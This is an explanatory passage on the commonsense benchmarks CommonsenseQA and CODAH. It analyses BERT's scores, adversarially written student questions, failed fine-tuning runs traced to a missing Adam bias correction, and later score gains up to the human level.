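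One remedy for a model that lacks everyday facts is to let it look them up. Talmor and colleagues searched Google for each question paired with each of its five options and saved the first 100 text snippets from each search, or 500 per question. BiDAF++, a model designed to find answers in a text, was given all of these snippets and scored 32.0%. ESIM, which was given no web text, scored slightly higher.

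BiDAF++ may have done poorly because the facts are not on the web, since nobody writes them down, or because it was too weak a model to find them among 500 snippets. The researchers did not give the snippets to BERT, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

The three-option version provides some evidence that the web held answers to some of the questions. The researchers had removed 2,988 questions from it because the right answer appeared in its own search results much more often than the distractors appeared in theirs. (The published version of CommonsenseQA no longer has this filter.) A reading model scored 66.3% on the removed questions and 41.6% on the 9,500 that remained, so about a quarter of the combined set was fairly easy to look up. But GPT-1's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points when the researchers put the removed questions back. If GPT-1 had mainly relied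 on the kind of word association that shows up in search results, it should have scored higher on those questions than on the rest.

Supplying facts from ConceptNet did not help much either. *KagNet* (2019) describes a system that looks up paths in the graph between the concepts in the question and those in each option, and combines them with BERT-Large's output. The system scored 58.9% on the test questions of version 1.11, compared with 56.7% for BERT-Large alone. Although the questions came from ConceptNet, the graph links the right answer and three of the four distractors to the source concept in the same way, so it does not contain the fact that distinguishes the right answer from those distractors.

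The graph can reveal which distractor a worker made up, since that one may lack such a link. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* therefore marks systems that use ConceptNet and warns that they may face only a four-way choice. That alone would raise chance level from 20% to 25%. The organizers later stopped accepting such systems.

The other remedy is more training data. Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on different numbers of questions, drew a curve through the scores and extended it. They estimated that BERT would reach about 75% with 100,000 training questions, ten times as many as they had. At 33 cents each, those questions would cost $33,000, and the model would still score well below people. Because training was unstable, each point on the curve is the best of three runs, which guards against failed runs but makes every point slightly too high.

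*KagNet* reports that BERT-Large scored 32.9% on CommonsenseQA after training on about 850 questions, 49.9% after 4,250 and 55.8% after 8,500. On SWAG it had needed only 64 questions to pass 59%. This difference would fit if SWAG's machine-written endings had an easily recognizable style and CommonsenseQA's answers, typically one or two words long, did not. CommonsenseQA may still contain subtler artifacts that a model needs more examples to find.

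The projection was based on an unchanged pre-trained model, but better models soon appeared. By August 2019, RoBERTa, with its improved pre-training, had scored 77.5% on the development questions using the original training set. It had reached the accuracy that the researchers expected to require ten times as many training questions.

### Knowledge stored and knowledge applied

BERT's score could come from knowledge stored in pre-training or from what it learned in fine-tuning, and the two controls above do not show how much is due to each. Cui and colleagues tried to separate them by freezing the smaller version of BERT after pre-training and training only the output layer. This version got 39.2% on development questions, compared with 58.6% when fine-tuning could change the whole model. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.24 and 0.48, so a very simple output layer achieved about half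 of BERT's margin over chance without any change to the knowledge inside the model.

The other half is harder to attribute. Fine-tuning could have taught BERT new facts, but only 15.8% of the pairs of source concept and right answer in the test questions also occurred in the training questions, so BERT cannot have learned most of those pairs from fine-tuning. It could still have learned other useful facts, because the fact that decides a question is usually not the pair itself. For example, a training question about a fountain might teach a model the fact needed for the question about the waterfall. Still, fine-tuning seems more likely to have mostly made BERT better at using information it already had, or at spotting what distinguishes right answers in this set.

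Cui and colleagues also examined BERT's attention heads, the twelve units in each layer that assign weights to determine how much each word draws on every other word. For each head in the top layer, they noted which answer option drew most strongly on the source concept. BERT answered 21% of questions correctly when none of the twelve heads favoured the right answer in this way, and 100% when all twelve did, though there were only 36 questions of the latter kind. Switching off the heads that best tracked the right answer lowered the score faster than switching off the others, which suggests that BERT was using these connections.

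They concluded that BERT solves the questions with relevant commonsense knowledge and not with superficial patterns. The first half is well supported, but the second goes beyond the evidence. ConceptNet contains the same link for the right answer and for most of the distractors, so the link between "river" and "waterfall" cannot decide the question by itself. Something in the rest of the sentence must have strengthened the connection for the right option. That could be an inference about upright cups and falling water, or just an association of "cup" and "water" with "waterfall", and the attention weights look the same in both cases.

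What BERT learned in fine-tuning was also of limited use on other tests. In *KagNet*, BERT-Large scored 56.5% on SWAG and 51.2% on a multiple-choice version of the Winograd schemas after fine-tuning only on CommonsenseQA. In Zhou and colleagues' test, it had scored 68.3% on SWAG without fine-tuning. The scoring methods differ, so this does not show that training on CommonsenseQA did harm. But the results do not support the idea that BERT had learned a general skill of applying common sense.

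By the end of 2019, there was good evidence that BERT had stored a considerable amount of everyday knowledge, at least about which things go together, but much weaker evidence about whether it could reason with that knowledge. One experiment in *oLMpics* tested reasoning more directly, though with encyclopedic facts instead of everyday ones. The researchers first trained each model on all the single facts it would need, such as which company Bill Gates founded. They then trained and tested it on questions that required two facts in sequence, such as where the headquarters of the company that someone founded is located. Each question had three options. None of the models beat the 54% scored by a simple network without their pre-training, while people scored 85%. The models may not have retained all the single facts, but training on those facts was clearly not enough for the models to combine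 them.

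## How students wrote CODAH against a model, 2018–2019

CODAH's writers saw how a model answered their questions and earned a reward when it got one wrong, whereas the workers who wrote CommonsenseQA's questions had no such feedback. Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) first used the name AQuA in their paper's title. The later name, CODAH, stands for "COmmonsense Dataset Adversarially-authored by Humans".

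Most of the writers were computer science students who had some idea of how the model worked. The researchers thank the autumn 2018 class of EECS 349, a machine learning course at Northwestern University taught by Doug Downey, one of the five researchers. In *EECS 349 Machine Learning*, Downey (2018) listed neural networks among the topics and asked for significant programming experience.

### Immediate and delayed credit

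The procedure ran as follows.

1. A student wrote a complete question in SWAG's format: a prompt, a subject and four completions, only one of which made sense.
2. A website passed the question to the target model and showed the student its answer at once. The target was BERT-Base, which the researchers had fine-tuned on SWAG, where it answered 80.7% of the validation questions correctly.
3. If the question was valid and the model chose a wrong completion, the student earned extra credit.
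4. The researchers cleaned the collected questions.
5. They fine-tuned the model on some of the students' questions and tested it on others. A student whose question still fooled the model earned the same amount of credit again.

The last step used cross-validation, which divides the questions into several parts, trains a model on all but one part and tests it on the part left out. Repeating this for every part tests a model on each question after training it on many of the others but not on that question.

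The immediate credit encouraged students to experiment. They could try an idea, see whether BERT answered wrong, and adjust the next question. On its own, this reward would also have encouraged them to repeat themselves. If a student found that BERT took "break the ice" literally, it would probably get ten more questions about breaking the ice wrong too, because it didn't learn from its mistakes.

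The delayed credit discourages such repetition. By the time the model is tested on one of the ice questions in cross-validation, it has trained on most of the others and may have learned that the literal reading is wrong. The delay also discourages annotation artifacts. If right answers tend to be long, for example, the fine-tuned model will have learned this, and questions that follow the pattern become easy. Chen and colleagues relied on this incentive to keep artifacts out and did not search for or filter them.

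But the incentive only works against patterns that many questions share, because the model may have too few examples to learn a rarer one. Students could also earn the delayed credit by going against a common pattern. If most right answers are long, a question with a short right answer may fool the fine-tuned model even if it takes little common sense to answer. Something similar happened by accident in CommonsenseQA, where training on some questions about a concept misled BERT on others.

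### Questions that failed to fool the model

Chen and colleagues kept every valid question, including those that BERT had answered correctly. CODAH is therefore adversarial only in that its writers were trying to come up with questions BERT would get wrong. By contrast, HellaSwag's filter selected for BERT's mistakes, and some human-written datasets, such as the reading test DROP, accepted only questions that a model had answered incorrectly.

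A later experiment shows how much this choice can matter. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had crowd workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some workers received a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled BERT-Large, and others had no model to fool. The researchers then measured how often BERT's answer exactly matched the key, on passages where at least one question had fooled it:

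- On the questions that had fooled it, BERT scored 0%, as it had to.
- On a random sample of everything the same group wrote about those passages, it scored 29.6%.
- On questions from the workers who had no model, it scored 32.5%.

Trying to fool BERT lowered its score by only about three points, while leaving out the failed attempts lowered it by another 30. Students who knew how BERT worked and wanted a better grade may have been more successful than crowd workers. Still, Chen and colleagues' collection method did not guarantee a low score for BERT, so BERT's score on CODAH depends on how well the students succeeded in fooling it. The score also does not measure performance on a neutral sample of everyday situations, because the students were looking for BERT's weak spots.

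### Cleaning the questions

Rewarding people for fooling a model also gives them a reason to write bad questions. If two completions are equally sensible, the model may well choose the one the student marked as wrong. The students received credit only for valid questions, so someone had to check them.

Four of the five researchers read all 4,149 submissions and removed 1,348 faulty or duplicate ones, almost a third. They first shuffled the answer options and hid the model's choice from whoever judged the question. Otherwise, they might have been more lenient with questions that had fooled BERT, which they were hoping for. This left 2,801 questions, and the researchers later removed another 25 duplicates for the public release.

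The finished set contains questions from 116 named people, plus 321 questions that other contributors submitted anonymously. The median named contributor wrote 20 of the questions that survived cleaning, and the most productive wrote 86. Any ten named contributors therefore wrote at most 31% of the set, whereas ten workers wrote more than 85% of CommonsenseQA. Learning the habits of a few writers would thus help a model less on CODAH. However, most of the writers were taking the same course, so they may have had similar ideas about what BERT would get wrong.

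### Five labelled categories and a large remainder

The researchers also read the whole set and labelled the questions that depend on one of five kinds of reasoning. The table shows an example of each kind with one of its three wrong answers. The quantitative example is paraphrased.

| Category | Questions | Prompt and subject | Right completion | One distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 249 (9%) | A man on his first date wanted to break the ice. He | made a corny joke | threw the ice at the wall |
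| Reference (who is meant) | 133 (5%) | Rose is walking the dog while Joseph cooks dinner. Rose | enjoys the fresh air | wags her tail with joy |
| Negation | 116 (4%) | The man's rebuttal was clearly not nonsensical. The rebuttal | had some reasons associated with it | did not make any sense |
| Polysemy (words with several meanings) | 108 (4%) | An architect retrieves his compass. He | draws building dimensions on a canvas | explores the open sea |
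| Quantitative | 87 (3%) | A woman walks two dogs to her car while holding a cat. She | puts all three animals in the back seat | puts all four animals in the back seat |
| Other | 2,108 (75%) | | | |

The examples show some of the students' methods. In the question about Rose, each distractor fits someone else in the scene. The one about wagging a tail fits the dog, and the two that mention a recipe and tomatoes for soup fit Joseph. All four completions relate to the prompt, so a model can't pick the right one on that basis alone. In the question about the car, the completions differ only in the number of animals, so a model given the completions without the prompt has little basis for choosing.

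These categories don't test only commonsense knowledge. Understanding "break the ice" requires knowing an English idiom, and the question about the car mainly requires adding two and one. The negation example would work with any subject that can make sense or not. A model could therefore lose points in these categories because it is weak at language or arithmetic, even if it has learned a great deal about dates, dogs and cars.

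The researchers did not record what kind of reasoning three quarters of the questions require. They had tried to devise categories that covered every question, but could not agree closely enough on how to apply them. They measured agreement with kappa, which adjusts the agreement rate for chance in the same way that the chance-corrected score adjusts accuracy. The full set of categories gave a kappa below 0.4, even after several revisions. With the five narrow categories, four of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.63 on 50 additional questions.

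The correction makes a large difference here because "other" is so common. If those 50 questions had the same mix as the whole set, two people assigning labels at random in these proportions would agree about 58% of the time. A kappa of 0.63 would then mean that the actual agreement was about 84%. This is decent, but some questions in the smaller categories could easily have been labeled differently. CommonsenseQA, by comparison, could at least report the ConceptNet relation behind every question.

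### What the human score of 95.3% proves

Three people answered 707 of the cleaned questions, a quarter of the set, and got 95.3% right on average. Corrected for chance, their score is 0.94, compared with 0.86 for people on CommonsenseQA. With 707 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, but three people are a small sample of the public. Chen and colleagues say that the four people who cleaned the questions were authors, but they don't say who these three were.

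People did well in every category. They answered all the questions on reference and negation correctly, 97.6% of the quantitative ones and 97.5% of those with idioms. They did worst on questions with words that have several meanings, at 91.7%. The sample probably contained only a few dozen of those, so a few errors would account for the difference. Some of them may also have been less clear. One distractor in the example has the architect compute the area of a circle, and he might reasonably use his compass in doing so.

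The researchers had already removed the questions they found ambiguous and kept only those they judged "natural and easily answerable from common sense", so a high human score was to be expected. People would have scored lower on the raw submissions. If they had guessed on the 1,348 questions that the researchers removed, they would have scored about 72% on the full 4,149. This estimate is pessimistic, because people can usually answer a misspelt or duplicate question.

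The researchers were right to remove ambiguous questions, since neither a person nor a model can be expected to answer them. But they may also have removed some questions that had a definite answer but were hard for people, because these weren't "easily answerable". That would have raised the human score while leaving in questions that were just as hard for models. The human score of 95.3% therefore doesn't show how well people would do on any common-sense question a student might think of.

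It does provide good evidence that bad questions are not the main reason for low model scores. They could account for a few percentage points of a model's error rate, but not for a gap of 25 or 30 points between models and people.

Agreement between the test takers on 50 additional questions hints that their errors were mostly slips rather than the result of wrong answer keys, though this is too small a sample to show more than that. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.89, which means that two people chose the same option about 92% of the time if right answers were spread evenly over the four positions. Two people who each slipped independently on about 5% of questions would agree about 91% of the time. Wrong keys would tend to produce shared errors, and therefore higher agreement.

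Chen and colleagues also took the high human score as a sign that the answers are commonsense knowledge. This does not follow as easily, because people also do very well on questions that test other skills, such as counting three animals or understanding a double negative.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) later separated the removal of ambiguous items from the human test more explicitly. They had experts write 1,000 statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not. They collected 15 judgements on each statement and removed the 21 statements on which nine or fewer judgements matched the intended answer. They then collected five new judgements on each remaining statement and used only these to measure human accuracy, which was 93.2%. Reusing the original 15 would have inflated the score, because the researchers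 had removed the statements on which those judgements least often matched the intended answer.

### The Build It, Break It contest

Chen and colleagues compare their method with an earlier contest, held at a 2017 workshop, in which teams of "builders" submitted language programs and teams of "breakers" wrote test sentences to make the programs fail. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the contest. Most entrants worked on film reviews, where a program had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative.

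The breakers saw only how the programs had classified 500 other sentences, and could not test their own. According to the timetable on the contest's web page, *Build It, Break It*, they then had a week to submit their sentences. They also had to write each one by slightly changing a sentence that the organizers supplied, so that the two versions formed a minimal pair. For example, "I love this movie!" could become "I'm mad for this movie!", which might confuse a program that treats "mad" as a negative word.

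A pair "broke" a program if the program classified one sentence correctly and the other incorrectly. The organizers scored each team of breakers with the formula

score = (1/N) × Σ_i (accuracy of program i × share of the team's pairs that broke program i)

where N is the number of programs and the accuracy is that on ordinary sentences. Breaking a good program therefore earned more than breaking a poor one. Across all the breakers' pairs, between 24% and 29% broke each of the six programs.

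CODAH's students had more freedom, since they wrote questions from scratch and saw the target model's answer each time. But they did not write minimal pairs, which make it easier to identify the cause of a failure. One team of breakers took a negative sentence about a film that was "a little too willing" to swoon and made it positive by changing the phrase to "just willing enough". All six programs still classified it as negative. Since nothing else had changed, the programs must have missed the effect of that phrase, at least in this sentence. But if BERT misses the question about Rose and the dog, it may have confused the two people or failed to connect a walk with fresh air, and there is no way to tell which from the question alone.

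Ettinger and colleagues had suggested letting breakers write sentences from scratch in future contests. They also found that some of the labels breakers gave their own sentences were questionable, and recommended an outside check. The CODAH researchers let students write from scratch and checked the work thoroughly, although they did this themselves rather than using outside checkers.

### Updating the target model

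The students wrote questions against a fixed model. For collecting tens of thousands of questions this way, Chen and colleagues advised updating the model as new questions arrive, which would require writers to keep finding questions that were difficult for the latest version. Chen and colleagues also recommended combining datasets that shared a format but came from different groups using different methods, instead of enlarging a single dataset.

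Updating the model gives students a way to cheat. For example, a student could first submit many questions in which the right answer always mentions food. Once the updated model had learned to choose food, the student could easily fool it with questions in which food was wrong. Cross-validation would weaken this trick, because the model would train on both kinds of question and learn that food is not a reliable sign. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested making the delayed credit larger than the immediate credit; in CODAH the two were equal.

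Other researchers soon tried updating the model under attack. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes three rounds of 1,000 attacks each on a program that detects offensive messages, with retraining on the new attacks after each round. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds. Crowd workers wrote statements about a set of ten paragraphs, and another program had to judge whether each statement followed from its paragraph. One group had no model to fool, another faced a fixed version of RoBERTa, and a third faced a version that the researchers retrained after every round. The retrained model became harder to fool, while the fixed one stayed about as easy throughout.

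The researchers then trained models on each group's statements and tested them on the experts' statements. After the first four rounds, the statements from workers with no model were the most useful for training. By the end, the model trained on statements written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on statements from workers with no model. This is evidence for updating the target, but mainly for producing training data. Chen and colleagues wanted test questions that stay difficult, so Wallace and colleagues' finding that the statements written against the updated model became harder from round to round is more relevant to their aim.

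## BERT's near-chance results in the CODAH paper and their correction, 2019–2020

In June 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that BERT-Large scored 49.6% on CODAH after training on the students' questions, and less than 29% in two other experiments. In their July revision, the same model scored 67.5%, and the two near-chance scores rose to 52.2% and 75.2%. Many of the June training runs had probably failed, so the low scores are not evidence that BERT lacked common sense.

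### The June and July scores

The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, so one trial consists of five runs, each with 2,241 training questions. In June, the scores for "CODAH only" and "SWAG, then CODAH" were averages of three trials, or 15 runs.

| Training | Test | BERT-Large, June | BERT-Large, July | GPT-1, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAH only | CODAH | 49.6% | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| SWAG, then CODAH | CODAH | 64.5% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
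| SWAG only | CODAH | 42.1% | about 42% | 38.1% |
| CODAH, answers only | CODAH, answers only | 28.4% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| 2,241 SWAG questions | SWAG | 28.7% | 75.2% | 63.6% |

GPT-1's scores barely changed in July, with one going from 62.4% to 62.3%. BERT's chance-corrected score after training on CODAH alone rose from 0.33 to 0.57, and BERT overtook GPT-1 as the best model. But the official record of the workshop paper still has the old abstract, in which Chen and colleagues report GPT-1's 65.3% as the best result.

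A failed training run cannot explain BERT's 42% on CODAH after training only on SWAG, because BERT scored 83.7% on SWAG after training on the full set. The students had written their questions to fool a smaller BERT with the same training, so a low score was unsurprising. GPT-1, which the students had not tried to fool, did even worse.

In July, Chen and colleagues switched from the training settings that Devlin and colleagues had recommended for BERT to settings they found by searching. They also began repeating any run in which the model scored below 30% on the test part.

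### Signs of failed runs in the June scores

The June scores already suggested that something had gone wrong with BERT's training. GPT-1's average varied by less than one point from trial to trial after training on the same questions, while BERT's had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, or 13.6 points in an experiment with fewer training questions. Chen and colleagues noticed this and warned that they could not be sure of any trend in BERT's scores after training on CODAH alone.

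BERT's 28.7% after training on 2,241 SWAG questions also conflicts with the experiment by Zellers and colleagues, in which BERT scored above 59% after training on 64. They gave BERT ten passes through the questions instead of the standard three, and reported its best score during training. BERT is unlikely to have learned more about SWAG from 64 questions than from 2,241, so the extra passes probably helped to prevent failed runs.

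Failed runs would explain the June figures well. The paper gives averages and not the scores of individual runs, so the following sums are only illustrations:

- The answer-only test consisted of one trial, or five runs. Four runs at 25% and one at 42% average 28.4%, which is the published score.
- For training on CODAH alone, there were 15 runs. Nine at 67.5% and six at 25% average 50.5%, close to the published 49.6%.
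- For training on SWAG and then CODAH, there were also 15. Fourteen at 67% and one at 25% average 64.2%, close to the published 64.5%.

Failed runs would also explain why BERT's trials differed so much. If successful runs score 67.5%, each failed run lowers its trial's average by 8.5 points.

The exact match for the answer-only test is less impressive than it looks, because the one successful run would have had to score 42%, ten percentage points below the July average. That run may have been only partly successful, or the old settings may have worked poorly on this test.

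The new settings could also have raised BERT's scores in July without reducing the number of failed runs, but probably only slightly. In June, BERT scored 67.3% after training on SWAG and then on 60% of CODAH. That score varied by only 0.6 points between trials, so probably none of those runs failed. With the new settings and a third more CODAH questions, BERT scored 69.5%, about two points higher.

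### How a fine-tuning run fails

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) and *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explain what happens in such runs. Neither study used CODAH, but both fine-tuned BERT-Large on small datasets with nearly the same settings.

One of these datasets was RTE, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It has about 2,500 training examples, slightly more than each CODAH run used. Mosbach and colleagues used the same main settings as Chen and colleagues had in June: 16 examples per step, three passes through the data and the same learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They repeated the training 25 times, varying only the random numbers, such as those that determine the order of the examples. BERT averaged 50.9%, below the 53% it would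 have scored by always giving the more common answer. The best run reached 67.5%. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment 50 times, BERT scored below 55% in 48% of the runs.

During training, the program calculates a gradient for each of BERT's internal numbers. The gradient indicates how the model's error would change if that number changed slightly. The calculation starts at the output and works back through BERT's 24 layers. Mosbach and colleagues found that in failed runs, the gradients were large only in the top layers and almost vanished in the lower ones. The lower layers therefore hardly changed, while the top layers changed a great deal without learning the task. The error on the training examples stayed at the level of guessing.

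Failed runs also damaged BERT's ability to predict hidden words, but the damage was limited to the top layers. Mosbach and colleagues could often recover the ability by restoring the pre-trained values in about the top ten layers of a failed model. The lower layers had evidently kept much of what BERT learned in pre-training. A score of 25% from a failed run is therefore not evidence that BERT lacks everyday knowledge.

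### The missing correction in Adam

Both studies traced much of the problem to a step missing from Adam, the method that decides how far to change each internal number. Adam keeps two running averages for each number, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m_t = 0.9 × m_(t−1) + 0.1 × g_t

v_t = 0.999 × v_(t−1) + 0.001 × g_t²

At step t it changes the number by

−(learning rate) × m_t / √v_t

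Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this by dividing m_t by 1 − 0.9^t and v_t by 1 − 0.999^t. Devlin and colleagues left this correction out of their BERT code, and several widely used programs inherited the omission.

Without bias correction, the early changes are too large. On the first step, m is a tenth of the gradient and √v is about 3% of it, so their ratio is about 3.2 when it should be 1. By step 10 the changes are about 6.5 times too large, and at step 100 they are still about 3.2 times too large.

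This does little harm on a large dataset. Three passes through SWAG take about 13,700 steps, and the excess is negligible for most of them. But a CODAH run with the June settings takes only about 420 steps, and even the last weight update is about 1.7 times too large. The standard settings raise the learning rate from a very low value over the first tenth of the steps, which offsets only part of the excess.

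Chen and colleagues did not state in June 2019 whether their version of Adam included bias correction. It probably did not, since they followed Devlin and colleagues' settings and used PyTorch. According to Zhang and colleagues, a popular PyTorch library for BERT omitted the correction by default until 11 July 2019.

The correction does not prevent every failure. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) used the corrected Adam with higher learning rates than usual, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed.

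Researchers had often blamed such failures on small datasets. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets down to 1,000 training examples each. When BERT made three passes through the smaller sets, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they instead trained it on the same examples for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one of 75 runs failed. With fewer examples to learn from, BERT still did worse than with the full data, but the failures came mainly from stopping training too soon.

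### Remedies for failed runs

Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring the correction and training for 20 passes instead of three. This raised BERT's average on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting the top few layers to random values before fine-tuning, because those layers may be too specialized for predicting hidden words. With the correction in place, this raised the average on RTE from 69.5% to 72.6%. Zellers and colleagues had kept BERT more stable on SWAG by using 64 examples per step and a longer period of low learning rates at the start.

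Another remedy is to train first on a large dataset for a related task. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018) tested this with 20 runs per task and found that far fewer runs scored near chance. Chen and colleagues had in effect used this remedy when they trained BERT on SWAG before CODAH.

The correction greatly reduced the apparent benefit of training on SWAG. In the June results, that training seemed to add 15 points to BERT's score on CODAH, but in the July results it added only two. It added about three to GPT-1's score in both. Most of BERT's apparent gain had therefore come from steadier training rather than everyday knowledge learned from SWAG's video captions.

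The July rule of repeating any run below 30% is flawed because it depends on test accuracy. Researchers normally avoid using test answers to decide which results to keep, since this can inflate a score. The rule probably did little harm here, because successful runs scored far above 30%. It replaced runs that had learned almost nothing and did not select the best of the successful ones.

Repeating runs under the rule could not have turned guessing into 52.2% on the answer-only test, although a score of 25% there could mean that the options contain no clues. Each test part has about 560 questions, and a model that guessed would exceed even 30% only about three times in a thousand.

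The researchers could have avoided the issue by checking the training loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Guessing among four options gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and in a failed run the loss stays near that value. This check doesn't require the test answers.

The July scores measure what BERT can do when training works, but not how often training works. A researcher who trained BERT once with the June settings could easily have got a much lower score.

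### CODAH and SWAG at equal size

BERT scored 83.7% on SWAG after training on about 73,000 questions, while CODAH provides only 2,241 training questions per run. To find out whether CODAH was harder or just smaller, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-1 and BERT on 2,241 SWAG questions. GPT-1 scored about the same on both sets, with 63.6% on SWAG and 62.4% on CODAH, and BERT did much better on CODAH than on SWAG. The researchers concluded in June that CODAH was not necessarily harder than SWAG when the training sets were the same size.

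The correction reversed this conclusion. With SWAG's training set cut to the size of CODAH's, BERT now scored 75.2% on SWAG and 67.5% on CODAH, and Chen and colleagues called CODAH's questions "somewhat more difficult". Training set size still explains about half of the original contrast, since the cut accounts for 8.5 of the 16 points between BERT's score on SWAG with full training and its score on CODAH.

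The new conclusion depends on BERT, since GPT-1's scores on CODAH and SWAG differ by only about one point. It also doesn't show that CODAH requires more common sense. SWAG may be easier for BERT because its machine-written endings contain more giveaways, even if the everyday knowledge it tests is no simpler.

### What BERT found in the answers alone

In the answer-only test in June, BERT scored 28.4% and GPT-1 scored 53.9%, where guessing would give about 25%. GPT-1's score was too high to be luck on 2,801 questions, so it already showed that the completions contained clues to the right answer, even though BERT had failed to use them.

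When training succeeded, BERT did about as well as GPT-1 without the questions, scoring 52.2%. Its margin over chance without the questions was 64% of its margin with them, compared with about four fifths on SWAG. CODAH's completions thus seem to contain somewhat less information about the right answer than SWAG's endings, although BERT had far fewer CODAH examples to learn from. Including the questions raised BERT's score by 15 points and GPT-1's by between eight and nine.

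Chen and colleagues replied that recognizing an absurd answer is part of common sense. Besides the phone call example, they mentioned a completion that anyone can reject without seeing the prompt, in which someone kicks a field goal, celebrates by turning into a fish and then quits football.

This is a fair point about such completions, but some questions, like the one about the animals in the car, have none. There may also be clues that have little to do with common sense, such as length, which Chen and colleagues mention. Students who had to invent three wrong completions may have given them a sillier tone, which a model could learn to recognize without understanding why they were wrong.

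Another comparison in their results counts somewhat against the reply. After training only on SWAG, BERT scored 42% on complete CODAH questions. After training on CODAH's completions, it scored 52% without seeing the questions. BERT seems to have learned a good deal about what right completions look like in this particular set, since if it were mainly using a general ability to spot absurd events, it should have been able to use much of that ability after training on SWAG. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the students had looked for questions that a SWAG-trained BERT would get wrong, and training on SWAG may have taught BERT to rely on clues that mislead it on CODAH.

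People could have taken the answer-only test too. If they had also chosen the right completion about half the time, common sense would be enough to explain BERT's score. Much worse results would have meant that BERT was using something else. The three people who scored 95.3% had seen the complete questions, so their result can't be used for this comparison.

In June, Chen and colleagues had also concluded that artifacts were not enough to bring models close to human accuracy on CODAH. This conclusion still holds after the correction, since even 69.5% is about 26 points below the human score.

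### Scores by category and training size

BERT did better on idioms than on quantitative questions, which involve counting or comparing. In Chen and colleagues' revised results, it scored 71.4% on idioms and 58.2% on quantitative questions, up from 69.5% and 51.5% in June. People scored about 97.5% on both. There were only 87 quantitative questions, so BERT's score on them has a standard error of about five points, but GPT-1 had an even larger gap in June, with 72.6% on idioms and 49.5% on quantitative questions.

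BERT may have done better on idioms than on counting because a model can learn what "break the ice" means from the many texts that use it, whereas it must work out the number of animals in a car from the prompt. This would fit a model that has stored a lot of knowledge but is weaker at applying it. However, the difference may be partly because the right answer is easier to identify from the completions alone in the idiom questions. The literal reading of an idiom is often absurd, as when the man on a date throws ice at the wall, while the options in the car example differ only in a number. Answer-only scores for each category would help to separate these explanations.

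In the June results, BERT's scores rose and fell irregularly as the training set grew. After training on SWAG, for example, it did worse with 80% of CODAH than with 60%. In the corrected July results, both models improved with more training questions, but the gains shrank as the set grew, especially for BERT.

In the June results, GPT-1's gains shrank as its training set grew. It scored 49.5% after training on about 560 CODAH questions, 57.1% after 1,120, 60.8% after 1,680 and 62.4% after 2,241. The first doubling of the training set added 7.6 points and the second added 5.3. Even if every further doubling also added 5.3 points, GPT-1 would need about 165,000 training questions to match people, nearly 60 times as many as CODAH contains.

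## Rising scores on CommonsenseQA and CODAH, 2019–2021

Scores on both CODAH and CommonsenseQA rose quickly after 2019 because the models improved, though neither test grew much. By December 2021, a system from Microsoft had scored half a percentage point above the human figure on CommonsenseQA. The table shows some of the scores along the way, using only results on the secret test questions.

| System | Year | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
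|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 2019 | 56.7% | 0.46 |
| BERT-Large with "align, mask and select" | 2019 | 62.2% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 72.1% | 0.65 |
| UnifiedQA | 2020 | 79.1% | 0.74 |
| DEKCOR, several models voting | 2021 | 83.3% | 0.79 |
| KEAR, one model | 2021 | 86.1% | 0.83 |
| KEAR, 39 models voting | 2021 | 89.4% | 0.87 |
| People, five workers voting | 2018 | 88.9% | 0.86 |

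Many papers report scores on CommonsenseQA's 1,221 development questions, whose answers are public, instead of on the test questions. Development scores are usually four to six points higher. The single KEAR model, for example, scored 91.2% on the development questions and 86.1% on the test. Researchers use the development questions to choose their best training run, which inflates the score, though probably by only a point or two. The development questions may also be easier. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a different test set, taken from the public questions, and RoBERTa-large still scored 4.4 points lower on it than on the development questions. A development score therefore can't be compared directly with a test score or with the human score.

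### Training on written explanations

One early approach gave BERT an explanation to read along with each question. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to explain the right answers to CommonsenseQA questions. For a question about a drunk man nobody could understand, a worker wrote that drunk people have difficulty speaking.

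GPT-1 learned from these examples to write an explanation using the question and its options, without the correct answer in its input. BERT then read the question, GPT-1's explanation and one option at a time. Rajani and colleagues called this system CAGE.

On the early, three-option version of CommonsenseQA, CAGE raised BERT's development score from 63.8% to 72.6%. It scored 64.7% on the test set, ten points above the previous best model. That model used GPT-1 instead of BERT, so some of the ten points probably came from BERT and not from CAGE's explanations.

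The gain disappeared on the five-option version, where BERT scored 55.7% with CAGE and 56.7% without it. It scored 58.2% when trained with human explanations but tested without them. With 1,140 test questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the explanations may have made no difference.

Rajani and colleagues found that BERT often chose another option even though GPT-1's explanation contained the right answer. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT-1 named the dresser drawer, but BERT did not pick it. This suggests that BERT sometimes had the fact it needed but failed to use it.

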